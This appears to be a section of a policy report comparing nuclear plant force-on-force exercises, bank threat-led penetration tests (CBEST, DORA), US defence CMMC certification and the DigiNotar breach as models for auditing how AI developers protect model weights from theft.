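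GAO also reported in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the design basis threat after the industry objected. GAO warned that the NRC appeared to be basing the threat on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than on what terrorists could do. A regulator has to consider cost at some point, because no private company can defend against every attack. But it would do better to describe the likely attackers first and then state which of them a plant does not have to stop, so that the government knows which ones it must handle itself. Anthropic's decision to exclude more insiders from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 standard, shortly before announcing that it met the standard, raises a similar concern.

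The mock attackers also had a conflict of interest. In 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply them. Wackenhut also guarded about half of US nuclear plants, so its attackers often faced guards who worked for the same company. If the attackers won convincingly, they could have embarrassed their employer and lost it a contract.

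The NRC responded by requiring a clear separation between the attackers and the plant's guards. A 2005 law also required the NRC to limit conflicts of interest. Military advisers assess the attackers' performance. However, the industry still manages the mock attackers. The trade association manages one team that the NRC uses, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage another.

### Letting plants test themselves

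In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules. In July, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading exercises and let plants run their own. The NRC had led two exercises at each plant every three years, but in January 2026 it began leading only one and observing another run by the plant. NRC staff proposed returning to two NRC-led exercises but letting plants write the scenarios, subject to the agency's approval (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). The Commission that heads the NRC accepted the change to the scenarios but not the return to two NRC-led exercises (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The January arrangement will continue until 2028, after which the NRC plans to lead none and observe one run by each plant.

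| Question | Up to 2025 | Approved or planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The NRC | The NRC, with more flexible rules if it adopts a proposal from June |
| Which attacker does it assume? | The design basis threat | The same threat, with a cap on how many of its features one exercise can combine |
| Who tests? | NRC inspectors, using mock attackers managed by the industry | After 2028, the plant, with NRC inspectors observing |
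| What do they test? | Plans and controls, plus two NRC-led mock attacks every three years | Fewer routine checks and, after 2028, one mock attack run by the plant |
| Who sees the result? | Congress sees the details, and the public sees totals | The public report will no longer give totals of effective and ineffective exercises |
| What follows a failure? | A formal finding and repairs, with tougher penalties for serious failings | Repairs, but no formal finding just for losing an exercise |

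Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the new approach in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that plant staff know their sites best, so involving them will make the scenarios more realistic, and that the NRC will still choose the target. He expects both sides to learn more once they stop thinking about who won. King adds that simulations and pauses in the action can distort the result.

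Edwin Lyman, a nuclear expert and longtime critic of the NRC, calls the planned exercises a "stage-managed event" in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). He argues that the conflict of interest violates the 2005 law.

Groom has a point about grades, because a plant that expects no penalty has less reason to write itself an easy scenario. But without grades or an outside tester, the public and Congress will find it much harder to tell whether a plant is getting worse. The NRC could have kept an occasional graded exercise alongside more frequent practice.

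The background paper lists three protections against conflicts of interest that NRC-led exercises have and plant-run exercises lack: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. Lyman's legal claim is uncertain because the law lets the NRC decide which protections are "necessary and appropriate". The law also says that the NRC "shall conduct" the evaluations, and it is debatable whether watching a plant test itself meets that requirement.

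King estimated that the staff's proposals would cut the minimum time the NRC spends inspecting each plant's security from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. As part of the cuts, the NRC will inspect cybersecurity, the area with the most findings, every three years instead of every two. King acknowledged that this could delay the discovery of problems that plants miss.

In June 2026, the NRC (2026) also proposed replacing many detailed security rules with broader goals. It estimated that the full package, which includes changes to drug testing and other rules, would save the industry and the NRC about $45–52 million a year, and said that plants would still have to protect against credible threats. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the proposal would let some plants rely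 on local police instead of their own armed guards. The group welcomed stronger protection against theft of certain nuclear fuels. The proposal was not yet final in late October, when the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the presidential order, a licensing rule (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

### Inspectors who stay at the plant

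The NRC also bases resident inspectors at the plants. They mainly look at safety, but they can notice a broken alarm or a missing guard on a day when nobody is preparing for an exercise. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that resident inspectors will continue to observe daily security under the new system.

King's plan gives resident inspectors at least 16 hours a year for a new check of security staffing, equipment and repairs, for which they will need some training. Visiting security specialists will spend at least 64 hours a year on a more detailed inspection. "Continuous oversight" therefore does not mean that someone is checking security all day, though a resident inspector can still notice problems during other work.

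NRC staff have also recommended longer postings for resident inspectors, and the Commission voted on the recommendation in September 2025, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers*. An inspector who stays longer will know the plant better but is also more likely to grow too friendly with its staff.

At an AI developer, a resident inspector could watch how staff handle routine requests for access to the weights. The inspector could also ask about a new storage site on the day it opens, rather than finding it in a list a year later. That would be especially useful because developers change their systems much more often than nuclear plants change their buildings.

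### Testing for the theft of model weights

A regulator could write a design basis threat for AI developers, so that they don't choose for themselves which attackers to defend against. *AI Security Priorities* calls for red-teaming standards that match tests to particular adversaries, and a design basis threat would be a good starting point for these. Testers could try to steal a dummy weights file, with agreement beforehand on how much of it must leave the company's systems to count as a theft. The regulator should choose the testers and have someone independent judge how hard they tried.

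Other features of the nuclear exercises, such as advance notice, would not work as well at an AI developer. Attackers at a plant have to appear in person, and the guards soon know that they are under attack, so the exercise mainly tests whether the guards can win the fight. A thief who copies weights may leave no sign, so a test also has to measure whether anyone notices. Advance notice would therefore undermine the test much more than it does at a plant. A few senior people could know about the test for safety reasons without telling the staff who monitor the network.

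One week would also be too short to test for a slow theft. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would copy less than 8% of a one-terabyte file in a week. Some tests should therefore run quietly for months.

The uranium factories are a closer comparison to AI developers because they also have to prevent theft. But their staff can measure how much uranium they have, and a shortage may reveal a theft. Copying a weights file causes no shortage, so an auditor has to rely on records of who read the file and how much data left the building.

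Passing a single mock attack is weaker evidence of security for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant, because the developer may face thousands of attempts. A hacker who fails can try again the next day from another country, whereas attackers who fail at a nuclear plant will probably be killed or arrested. Developers also cannot rely on the military to stop foreign governments, as nuclear plants can, because governments are among the most likely thieves and can attack without sending anyone across a border.

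## Intelligence-led attack tests of banks

Large banks in Britain and the EU undergo simulated attacks that last for months, without the knowledge of the staff who defend their networks. Unlike ordinary penetration tests, these tests begin with research into the groups most likely to attack the bank. Hired attackers then use those groups' methods against the live systems behind services such as payments. Regulators call this threat-led penetration testing.

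The Bank of England has run its version, CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework for EU authorities, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), TIBER-EU now serves as detailed guidance for these tests, while only DORA and its technical rules are legally binding.

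Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), cover banks whose failure could damage the financial system. They also cover clearing houses, major exchanges, very large insurers and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year. An authority can excuse a firm if its risks do not justify a test. In Britain, regulators choose firms as part of normal supervision and can also request a test after an incident, according to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

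### Choosing the targets

A DORA test starts when the authority sends the bank a letter. The bank sets up a small control team to manage the test and has six months to submit a scope document. The document lists every function the bank considers critical or important and gives a reason for each one it leaves out of the test, so the authority can question the omissions. For each function it includes, the bank names the supporting systems, any suppliers that run them, and "flags", which are targets for the attackers to reach, such as the ability to approve a large payment. The bank's management and the authority must both approve the document.

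A firm has less control over the scope of a CBEST test, because the regulator proposes which services to test and the firm then identifies the systems that support them.

### Studying the likely attackers

An outside company then studies the bank as an attacker would, typically for about four weeks. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and details employees have posted online that would help an attacker. It also profiles the groups that might attack the bank and describes how each would carry out an attack.

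The control team's leader chooses at least three of the resulting scenarios. At most one can involve a speculative future threat, and the rest must be based on evidence about real attackers. The company's report must include scenarios that disrupt a service, corrupt data and expose confidential information.

### At least 12 weeks of attack

The attackers have at least 12 weeks to get in, move through the network and reach the flags. They report to the control team and the authority every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so they can test the defences further in. This partly makes up for their limited time, since a real attacker could keep trying for a year.

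The test can continue even if a defender notices something. The control team includes people senior enough to hear about any alarm, and they try to stop it from spreading without revealing the test. For example, they might stop a colleague from reporting the test to the authorities as a real attack.

### Replay, repairs and attestation

After the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The attackers submit a report within four weeks. The defenders then write their own, matching each step of the attack to what they detected and to entries in their logs. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together. They also hold a joint exercise, which can cover attacks the attackers had no time to try.

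After the authority has checked both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the underlying cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible and the risk of leaving it unrepaired.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank conducted the test according to the rules. The attestation lists the dates, the functions tested and the length of the attack, but need not include whether the attackers reached their targets.

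### Who knows, and who attacks

Only the control team, the bank's management, the authority and the two hired companies should know about a DORA test. If the defenders find out, the authority may refuse the attestation.

The bank chooses and pays both companies, which creates the same conflict of interest as in a SOC 2 audit, but the authority can block an unsuitable choice and follows the test throughout. An outside attack team normally needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Between them, they must have worked on at least five previous tests. The team's company also needs five references and insurance against misconduct and negligence.

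Some firms can use their own staff as attackers if the authority agrees. The internal team needs a leader and at least two others, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's IT provider for at least 12 months. Every third test must use outsiders, and the largest banks, which the ECB supervises, must always use them. An outside company always gathers the intelligence, since the bank's own staff might overlook what an outsider would notice.

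For CBEST, firms have to hire companies accredited by the Bank of England, and certified specialists must approve all the main work. The Bank also encourages firms to change companies between tests, because a new team may try different methods.

### What the 2025 tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. This figure is hard to interpret without the number of failed attempts, and it combines tactics that range from collecting employees' names online to taking over powerful accounts.

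The testers exploited weaknesses in five areas:

- **Systems and data:** computers without the latest security updates, and poorly encrypted data
- **Accounts:** weak or exposed passwords, and staff with more access than they needed
- **Detection:** badly adjusted alerts, and difficulty noticing data leaving the network
- **Networks:** too little separation between important systems
- **Staff:** people who fell for deceptive messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and help desks that did not properly check who was calling

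The detection problems are the most relevant to the theft of model weights. The Bank does not say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness.

The firms exceeded their targets in every category for gathering and using intelligence about attackers, though the scores were largely self-assessed. Even an excellent intelligence team cannot protect a bank if its staff keep passwords in a spreadsheet.

Some of these weaknesses were basic, although CBEST had been running for more than a decade. The Bank warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying causes in place, so vulnerabilities recur. A firm that deletes one exposed password without changing how its staff store passwords will probably have another exposed one by the next test.

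Repeated tests therefore do not guarantee good everyday security. The findings do not show that the tests are useless, however, because different firms may take part each year and attackers' methods improve. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) reported that firms with more mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated attackers. Regulators could measure the effect of testing by having new testers retry the attack routes that worked in a firm's previous test.

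### Why there is no pass mark

The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* says CBEST is "not a pass/fail test". A skilled team with several months and occasional help will often reach something important, so a bank could fail even if its security was better than most. A fair pass mark would also be hard to set, because banks face different scenarios and their attackers may get different amounts of help.

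A pass mark would give banks a stronger reason to make the test easy. The guide already warns that a firm might exclude weak systems, tip off the defenders or pressure the testers to write a favourable report. It tells testers to report such behaviour to the regulator.

After the report, the firm has to carry out a repair plan. The regulator follows the repairs, often for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm must confirm when it has finished each one. The US nuclear regulator is also moving away from grades, but it plans to let plants run their own mock attacks, while bank supervisors monitor the test much more closely.

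The disadvantage is that outsiders, such as customers, cannot find out how a particular bank did and could easily mistake an attestation for a statement that the bank is secure.

| Question | CBEST | DORA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | UK financial regulators | EU law, with TIBER-EU as guidance |
| Which attacker does it assume? | Groups likely to target the firm, including states, criminals and insiders | Groups likely to target the firm, plus at most one speculative threat |
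| Who tests? | Accredited companies that the firm hires | Companies that the firm hires, or its own staff in some cases |
| What do they test? | The live systems, staff and processes behind important services | The live systems, staff and processes behind critical functions |
| Who sees the result? | The firm and its regulators; the public sees anonymous findings | The firm and its authorities |
| What follows a failure? | Repairs, which the regulator tracks | Repairs, but no attestation if the firm broke the rules of the test |

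### Objections and safeguards

Attacking live systems can crash them, damage data or expose secrets. Testers use live systems because a copy, though safer to attack, would probably lack the forgotten accounts and busy staff that make the real system vulnerable. The control team assesses the risks beforehand and can pause the test at any time. Testers must not deliberately interrupt critical services, and they must remove any back doors they installed when the test ends. In CBEST, they can stop once they are able to launch a destructive attack. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot remove the risk.

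The tests also take a lot of work. A CBEST test takes about 9 to 12 months on average and requires time from senior staff. DORA limits the burden by exempting firms whose risks do not justify a test, and companies in the same group can sometimes share one.

Qualified testers may be hard to find. In exceptional cases, DORA lets a firm hire testers who don't meet its requirements if the firm takes steps to reduce the extra risk. This allows testing to continue, but a weak team that finds nothing could give the bank false confidence, so it would sometimes be better to delay the test.

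Another objection is that the testers mostly imitate known attackers. CBEST deliberately focuses on probable attacks rather than all possible ones, so it could miss a new method. The concern is growing, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says advances in AI agents and openly available models are making cyber risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. DORA's speculative scenario can cover some new methods. The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in a separate stress test in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

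Even a known attacker may have far more resources than the testers. The smallest outside team DORA allows, three people working for 12 weeks, provides 36 person-weeks. An attacker in RAND's OC3 class has ten people for several months, which is 130 person-weeks if they work for three months. CBEST testers are supposed to say what else they could have achieved with more time and resources, which helps, but their answer is only an estimate.

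Testers also have to obey the law. The ECB says contracts should forbid them from bribing, blackmailing or threatening employees. The control team can simulate a successful bribe by giving the testers an employee's account, but this does not show how easy it would be to bribe someone.

### A test with a dummy weights file

The same procedure would suit an AI developer well. For example, a developer that keeps its weights in three stores, one of them at a cloud partner, would list all three, along with its backup and training systems, and justify any exclusions. The cloud partner would have to agree to take part.

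The control team would put a one-terabyte dummy file in each store, with a name that suggests an unreleased model. Each file would contain random data, which looks much like encrypted weights, and would need the same permissions, encryption and monitoring as the real files. If the developer also plants fake weights as traps, the dummy must not set off any alarm that the real weights would not.

After studying the developer, the intelligence company might propose three scenarios:

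1. A criminal group persuades the help desk to reset an engineer's password.
2. A disloyal engineer tries to copy the weights using ordinary access.
3. A technician at the cloud partner tries to copy them for a rival.

The flags could include getting into the business network, gaining permission to read the one-terabyte dummy file and moving 250 gigabytes of it outside. A quarter of the file is enough because a thief might compress real weights to that size, while the dummy file's random data cannot be compressed. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 23 days, so testers who needed eight weeks to reach the file could still finish within the 12-week minimum test. Moving the whole file would take longer than 12 weeks.

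The testers should not open or copy the real weights, even if they find a way to reach them. They could prove they had access by showing the control team their permissions.

| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The testers move 250 gigabytes out unnoticed, without a leg-up | An outsider can steal the weights, and the monitoring misses it | How many other routes exist |
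| They do the same after receiving an engineer's account | A disloyal engineer, or someone who takes over the account, can steal the weights | How hard it is for an outsider to get such an account |
| The defenders stop the transfer after five gigabytes | The monitoring can catch this method at this speed | Whether it would catch a slower transfer or a stolen disk |
| The testers never reach a store | Their methods did not work in the time available | Whether a larger or more patient team would succeed |

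If the defenders stopped the first transfer, the control team could let the testers try a slower one, as long as the defenders still did not know it was a test. The report should give both results, because defenders who detect the first attempt may still miss the second.

In the replay, the defenders would look for a log entry for each step the testers took. Suppose the testers had used a backup account that still worked months after its owner left, and the logs did not record what it copied. Deleting the account would close that route, but the repair plan should also fix the process for removing former employees' access and make the backup system record every copy. New testers could then try to steal the file through a different old account.

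## Third-party certification of US defence suppliers

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them keep sensitive information on their own computers, and for years the department relied on their promises to protect it. In 2020 it set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was meant to have outside assessors check the companies with more sensitive information. In July 2026 the department suspended the requirement for outside certification, four months before it was due to become widespread in new contracts.

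### Promises that nobody checked

Most of the programme concerns "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts but does not classify as secret. Since 2016, contractors that hold it have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. Their contracts required this, but the offices that awarded them had no process for checking whether companies complied.

For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. It could inspect only nine, because the other 17 had expired contracts, held no controlled information or kept it on government systems. It found weaknesses at all nine, including missing multifactor login, weak passwords, known but unrepaired flaws and poor physical security.

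The auditors did not choose the contractors at random, so their result cannot be used to estimate the industry's failure rate. If the nine had been a random sample, the auditors could have said with 95% confidence that at least about 72% of similar contractors had weaknesses.

The 17 contractors that the auditors could not inspect point to another problem. The department did not track which companies held controlled information, so it didn't know whom to check. An AI developer without a full list of the copies of its weights would likewise not know everything it needed to check.

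Contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, ranging from lost equipment to data taken by intruders. In a separate case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud service for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly.

Self-assessment may still be unreliable. Poireault's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reported that contractors' scores reached a record high in 2026, but that the contractors themselves doubted them. Two surveys described in Kovacs's *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (2026) also suggest that self-assessment is unreliable. However, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind those surveys, sell help with meeting the requirements, so they benefit if contractors feel unprepared.

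### The three levels

The level a company needs depends on the information it will handle under a particular contract. The table shows the programme as designed, based mainly on GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Since the suspension, contracts may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.

| Question | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it protect? | Contract information not meant for the public | Controlled unclassified information | Controlled information for the highest-priority programmes |
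| Who sets the standard? | Federal purchasing rules, with 15 requirements | NIST, with 110 requirements | NIST, with the same 110 plus 24 that the department chose from a list of 35 |
| Which attacker does it assume? | None in particular | None in particular | Skilled, persistent intruders, including those working for states |
| Who tests? | The company | The company or, for defence-related information, an outside firm it hires | The department's own assessment centre |
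| What do they test? | Whether the company meets each requirement | Whether the company meets each requirement | The 24 extra requirements, once the company has passed Level 2 |
| Who sees the result? | The department | The department | The department |
| What follows a failure? | The company cannot win contracts that need this level | The same, though it may get time for minor repairs | The same, though it may get time for minor repairs |

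### Scores, repairs and yearly affirmations

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The lowest possible score is −203. A company with at least 88 points can pass conditionally, but only if each unmet requirement is worth one point, with a narrow exception for encryption. It then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements.

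A company with 22 one-point gaps could get a conditional pass with 88 points, while one whose only gap was a lack of multifactor login would score 105 and fail. A standard for weight security should copy this rule. It could let a developer finish its training records later, but refuse even a conditional pass while one engineer acting alone can copy the weights.

A Level 2 or 3 pass lasts three years, counted from the conditional pass if there was one. A senior company official must affirm every year that the company still meets the requirements, or the pass lapses. At Level 1, companies assess themselves every year and cannot postpone repairs.

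The yearly affirmation makes a named person responsible, but an outside assessor may not return for three years. That is too long for an AI developer, which could build several new data centres in that time.

### The price of a false affirmation

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who affirms compliance without checking can make the company liable. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

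In March 2025, MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million. According to the Justice Department, the company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021 under the scoring system that CMMC later adopted. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. A whistleblower received $851,000.

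The false score stood for more than two years, and the company knew about the problem for the last 11 months of that time. The case shows how much a self-assessment can differ from an outsider's result, although one case cannot show how often this happens.

The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of similar settlements throughout 2025. Before the suspension, the compliance company Summit 7 wrote in *We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026) that there had been none so far in 2026. It added that insiders believed more than 100 cases were waiting and that staff cuts at the Justice Department were a likely cause of the delay.

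The threat of liability under the False Claims Act is more useful because the requirements are fixed. NIST has already written all 110 of them, so a defence contractor can't lower its legal risk by making vague promises, as a developer can under California's SB 53. But the False Claims Act protects government money, so it would not normally apply to a developer that misled only its private customers about weight security.

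### Why the outside checks stopped

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and required self-assessments in new contracts. The second phase, due a year later, was to require third-party certification for Level 2. Level 3 requirements were to follow in 2027 and full implementation in 2028. The Department of War suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026 and set up a task force to review the programme.

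Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to Air University. In 2021, the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification would cost up to about $593,800 per small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure may include preparing for an assessment. Companies that already held controlled information should have done much of that preparation years earlier, but the cost could still drive some of them away from defence work.

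There was also a dispute about whether the programme had enough assessors. GAO counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025. Host reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) that there were around 100 firms by May 2026, and that experts said the department needed thousands of assessors. The compliance company CyberSheath said that assessors were taking bookings six to nine months ahead.

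About 1,600 companies had Level 2 certificates by June 2026, according to the software vendor PreVeil. That is 2% of the 80,000 or more that needed one by the estimate in Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* (2026). A shortage of assessors only partly explains the low number. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February, when they had capacity for 1,496, and blames contractors that were not ready. Summit 7 also dismissed the shortage, and expected certificates to reach the department's end-of-2027 target a year early.

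All these companies sell CMMC-related services, so their figures need some caution. If ISI's figures are right, certifying 80,000 companies would take more than 50 years at February's pace. At full capacity it would take about four and a half years, which is still longer than a certificate lasts. Contractors' lack of readiness was therefore the immediate problem, but the programme would have run short of assessors once more contractors were ready.

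GAO warned in March that the department had not planned for a shortage. Officials replied that they could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not address the cause of the shortage and, if used often, could defeat the purpose of the programme. The department agreed to plan for such risks, and it suspended the requirement four months later.

### What should replace them

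For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a few government-led assessments. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) says the department is also using a list of ten basic standards, called "Brilliant at the Basics", as a practical benchmark.

The review drew more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said more than half favoured a pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). She argued that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment shows only how a company is doing on one date. She added that CMMC protects data but does little to keep a factory's machines running during an attack.

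Assessors asked how the department would now know whether suppliers were following the rules. The Cyber AB, the private body that authorises assessment firms, defended the programme as market-based and "the converse of bureaucracy", but supported reducing duplicated paperwork. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed any loosening of the standard (Arrington, 2026).

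A self-assessment every three years has the same limits that Davies rightly sees in a single inspection, and it is less independent. It also brings back much of the arrangement that failed in 2019. Surprise government inspections of a random sample of contractors would cost less than certifying everyone and would give companies a reason to report their scores honestly. Automated checks could cover the time between inspections.

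The task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

CMMC still uses a 2020 version of NIST's requirements, although NIST published a new one in May 2024. Updating the training and exams for assessors could take up to a year after the defence department changes its rules. A standard for AI developers would go out of date even faster, so it should keep detailed technical requirements in a document that the regulator can revise quickly.

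### Who checks the assessors

The Defense Department does not pay the Cyber AB. Assessment firms pay it application and activation fees, so it has a financial reason to approve them. The firms must meet 12 requirements, including background checks and a review of foreign ownership.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) covered 11 of the 48 firms that ExecutiveGov says had been authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB had authorised two without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct on file, and four without verifying that the quality control lead was certified. For all 11, the Cyber AB had not adequately checked that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead.

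The Inspector General blamed the department for having no process to check the Cyber AB's decisions. Officials planned to rely instead on an international standard for accreditation bodies. They partly agreed with the ten recommendations, but five remained unresolved when the audit came out. The recommendations they accepted included having the Cyber AB verify every firm's quality lead and suspend any firm whose lead was not certified.

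These failures do not show that any contractor received a certificate it did not deserve. The firms had met the other ten requirements, and the audit found that government assessors had generally made sure the firms' computer systems were secure. But the missing checks were basic, which makes the more difficult judgements harder to trust.

Having the government test the assessment firms' own security is a good idea for AI audits too, and the proposed body to inspect AI auditors could do the testing. That body should not depend on fees from the firms it approves, or at least should not earn more by approving more of them.

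### Level 3 and the theft of weights

Level 3 is the part of CMMC most relevant to weight security. Its extra requirements address advanced persistent threats and include a penetration test at least once a year and a security team on duty or on call around the clock. The government conducts the assessments itself, so a contractor cannot look for a more lenient firm.

Level 3 does not specify how large an operation a contractor should withstand. The intruder could be a group in RAND's OC3 class or an intelligence service in OC5, so a Level 3 pass cannot be converted into a RAND security level. The assessors check a list of requirements and do not have to attempt a theft.

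The department left 11 requirements out of Level 3, including one that two people authorise sensitive operations. A contractor could therefore pass even if one engineer could copy its most sensitive files without anyone else's approval. An auditor of weight security would have to add this requirement, and a limit on outbound data based on the size of the weights.

The auditor would also face technical problems that Level 3 does not address. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually permitted operations to get data out of an AI chip, and that current chips cannot prevent this.

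Later versions of the SL5 draft will map its requirements to Impact Level 6, the department's rules for cloud services that hold secret information. This makes sense because CMMC covers only unclassified information. Passing a CMMC Level 3 assessment would be useful evidence that a developer runs its ordinary systems well, but weak evidence that it could stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

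### Security rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

In December 2025, Congress used section 1513 of the annual defence authorisation act to tell the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security rules for the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then add the framework to its contract rules and CMMC, so that it binds companies that develop, store or host AI for the department. The act's definition of this AI includes model weights.

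*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in the AI law database AGORA, says that the department must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits and is encouraged to work with companies and universities. A neighbouring section, on AI that the department itself uses, calls for a policy against risks such as unauthorised access and corrupted training data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

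As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published the framework for suppliers. The suspension of outside certificates makes the framework's future less certain. If it were added to CMMC as the program now stands, AI developers might assess themselves. The department could instead send its own assessors, which would be practical because it buys advanced models from only a few companies.

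Section 1513 could still be the quickest way to get outside checks of weight security in the United States, because the department can refuse to buy from a developer that fails. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding audit requirements to government purchasing, with particularly strong requirements for defence. The pressure on a developer would depend on how much it wanted the contracts, and a company that did not sell to the department could ignore the rules.

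The framework's scope will matter as much as its list of controls. Under CMMC, a contractor can keep controlled information in a small, separate part of its network and have only that part assessed. This works for a set of drawings stored only there. But an AI developer might run a model for the department in a well-guarded data centre while serving ordinary customers with the same weights from a less secure one. A thief would target the less secure one, so the framework should cover every copy of the weights, including those the department never uses.

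## Audits of web certificate authorities and the DigiNotar breach

Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for the identity of websites. One that loses the trust of browser makers can lose its whole business, while a defence supplier that fails its assessment may lose only some government contracts. The Dutch authority DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011, less than a month after the public learned that an intruder had misused its signing keys. An auditor had certified the company less than eight months before the break-in.

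### Signing keys and the audits that protect them

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website sends a certificate, a file that links the site's address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority has signed the file with its own secret key, and the browser checks the signature against a list of authorities that the browser's maker trusts.

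Browsers generally accept a certificate for any website from any authority they trust, so someone who can use one authority's signing key can impersonate websites that never dealt with that authority. Like model weights, a signing key is a digital secret whose misuse can harm people who have never heard of the company guarding it.

Browser makers require certificate authorities to pass regular audits, and the two main kinds are WebTrust and ETSI. In a WebTrust audit, which uses criteria from the accounting profession, the authority's managers state that their controls protect its keys and verify who is applying for certificates. An accounting firm then gives an opinion on that statement. In an ETSI audit, a certification body checks the authority against standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. In both cases, the authority chooses and pays the auditor. Website owners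 and users depend on the result, but few see it.

People use "qualified" certificates for legally binding signatures. Dutch law presumed that a company issuing them met the legal requirements if it had a valid ETSI audit certificate from an approved auditor, as the Rotterdam district court explained in its DigiNotar judgment (Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013)).

### The break-in

PricewaterhouseCoopers certified on 1 November 2010 that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" met the ETSI standards. The latest audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

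The security company Fox-IT investigated. The table follows the timeline that Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) set out in its final report, *Black Tulip*.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters through DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
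| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and begins to cancel them |
| 4 August | Large-scale use of a false Google certificate begins in Iran |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust and takes over DigiNotar's operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

Investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list might be incomplete. The certificates carried 53 names, including those of Google, Facebook and the CIA. The attackers used the Google certificate to redirect people to fake Google pages or intercept their traffic, which could have exposed their emails and passwords. Browsers that received the certificate sent requests to DigiNotar to check that it was still valid. These requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.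 The number of people affected is uncertain, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

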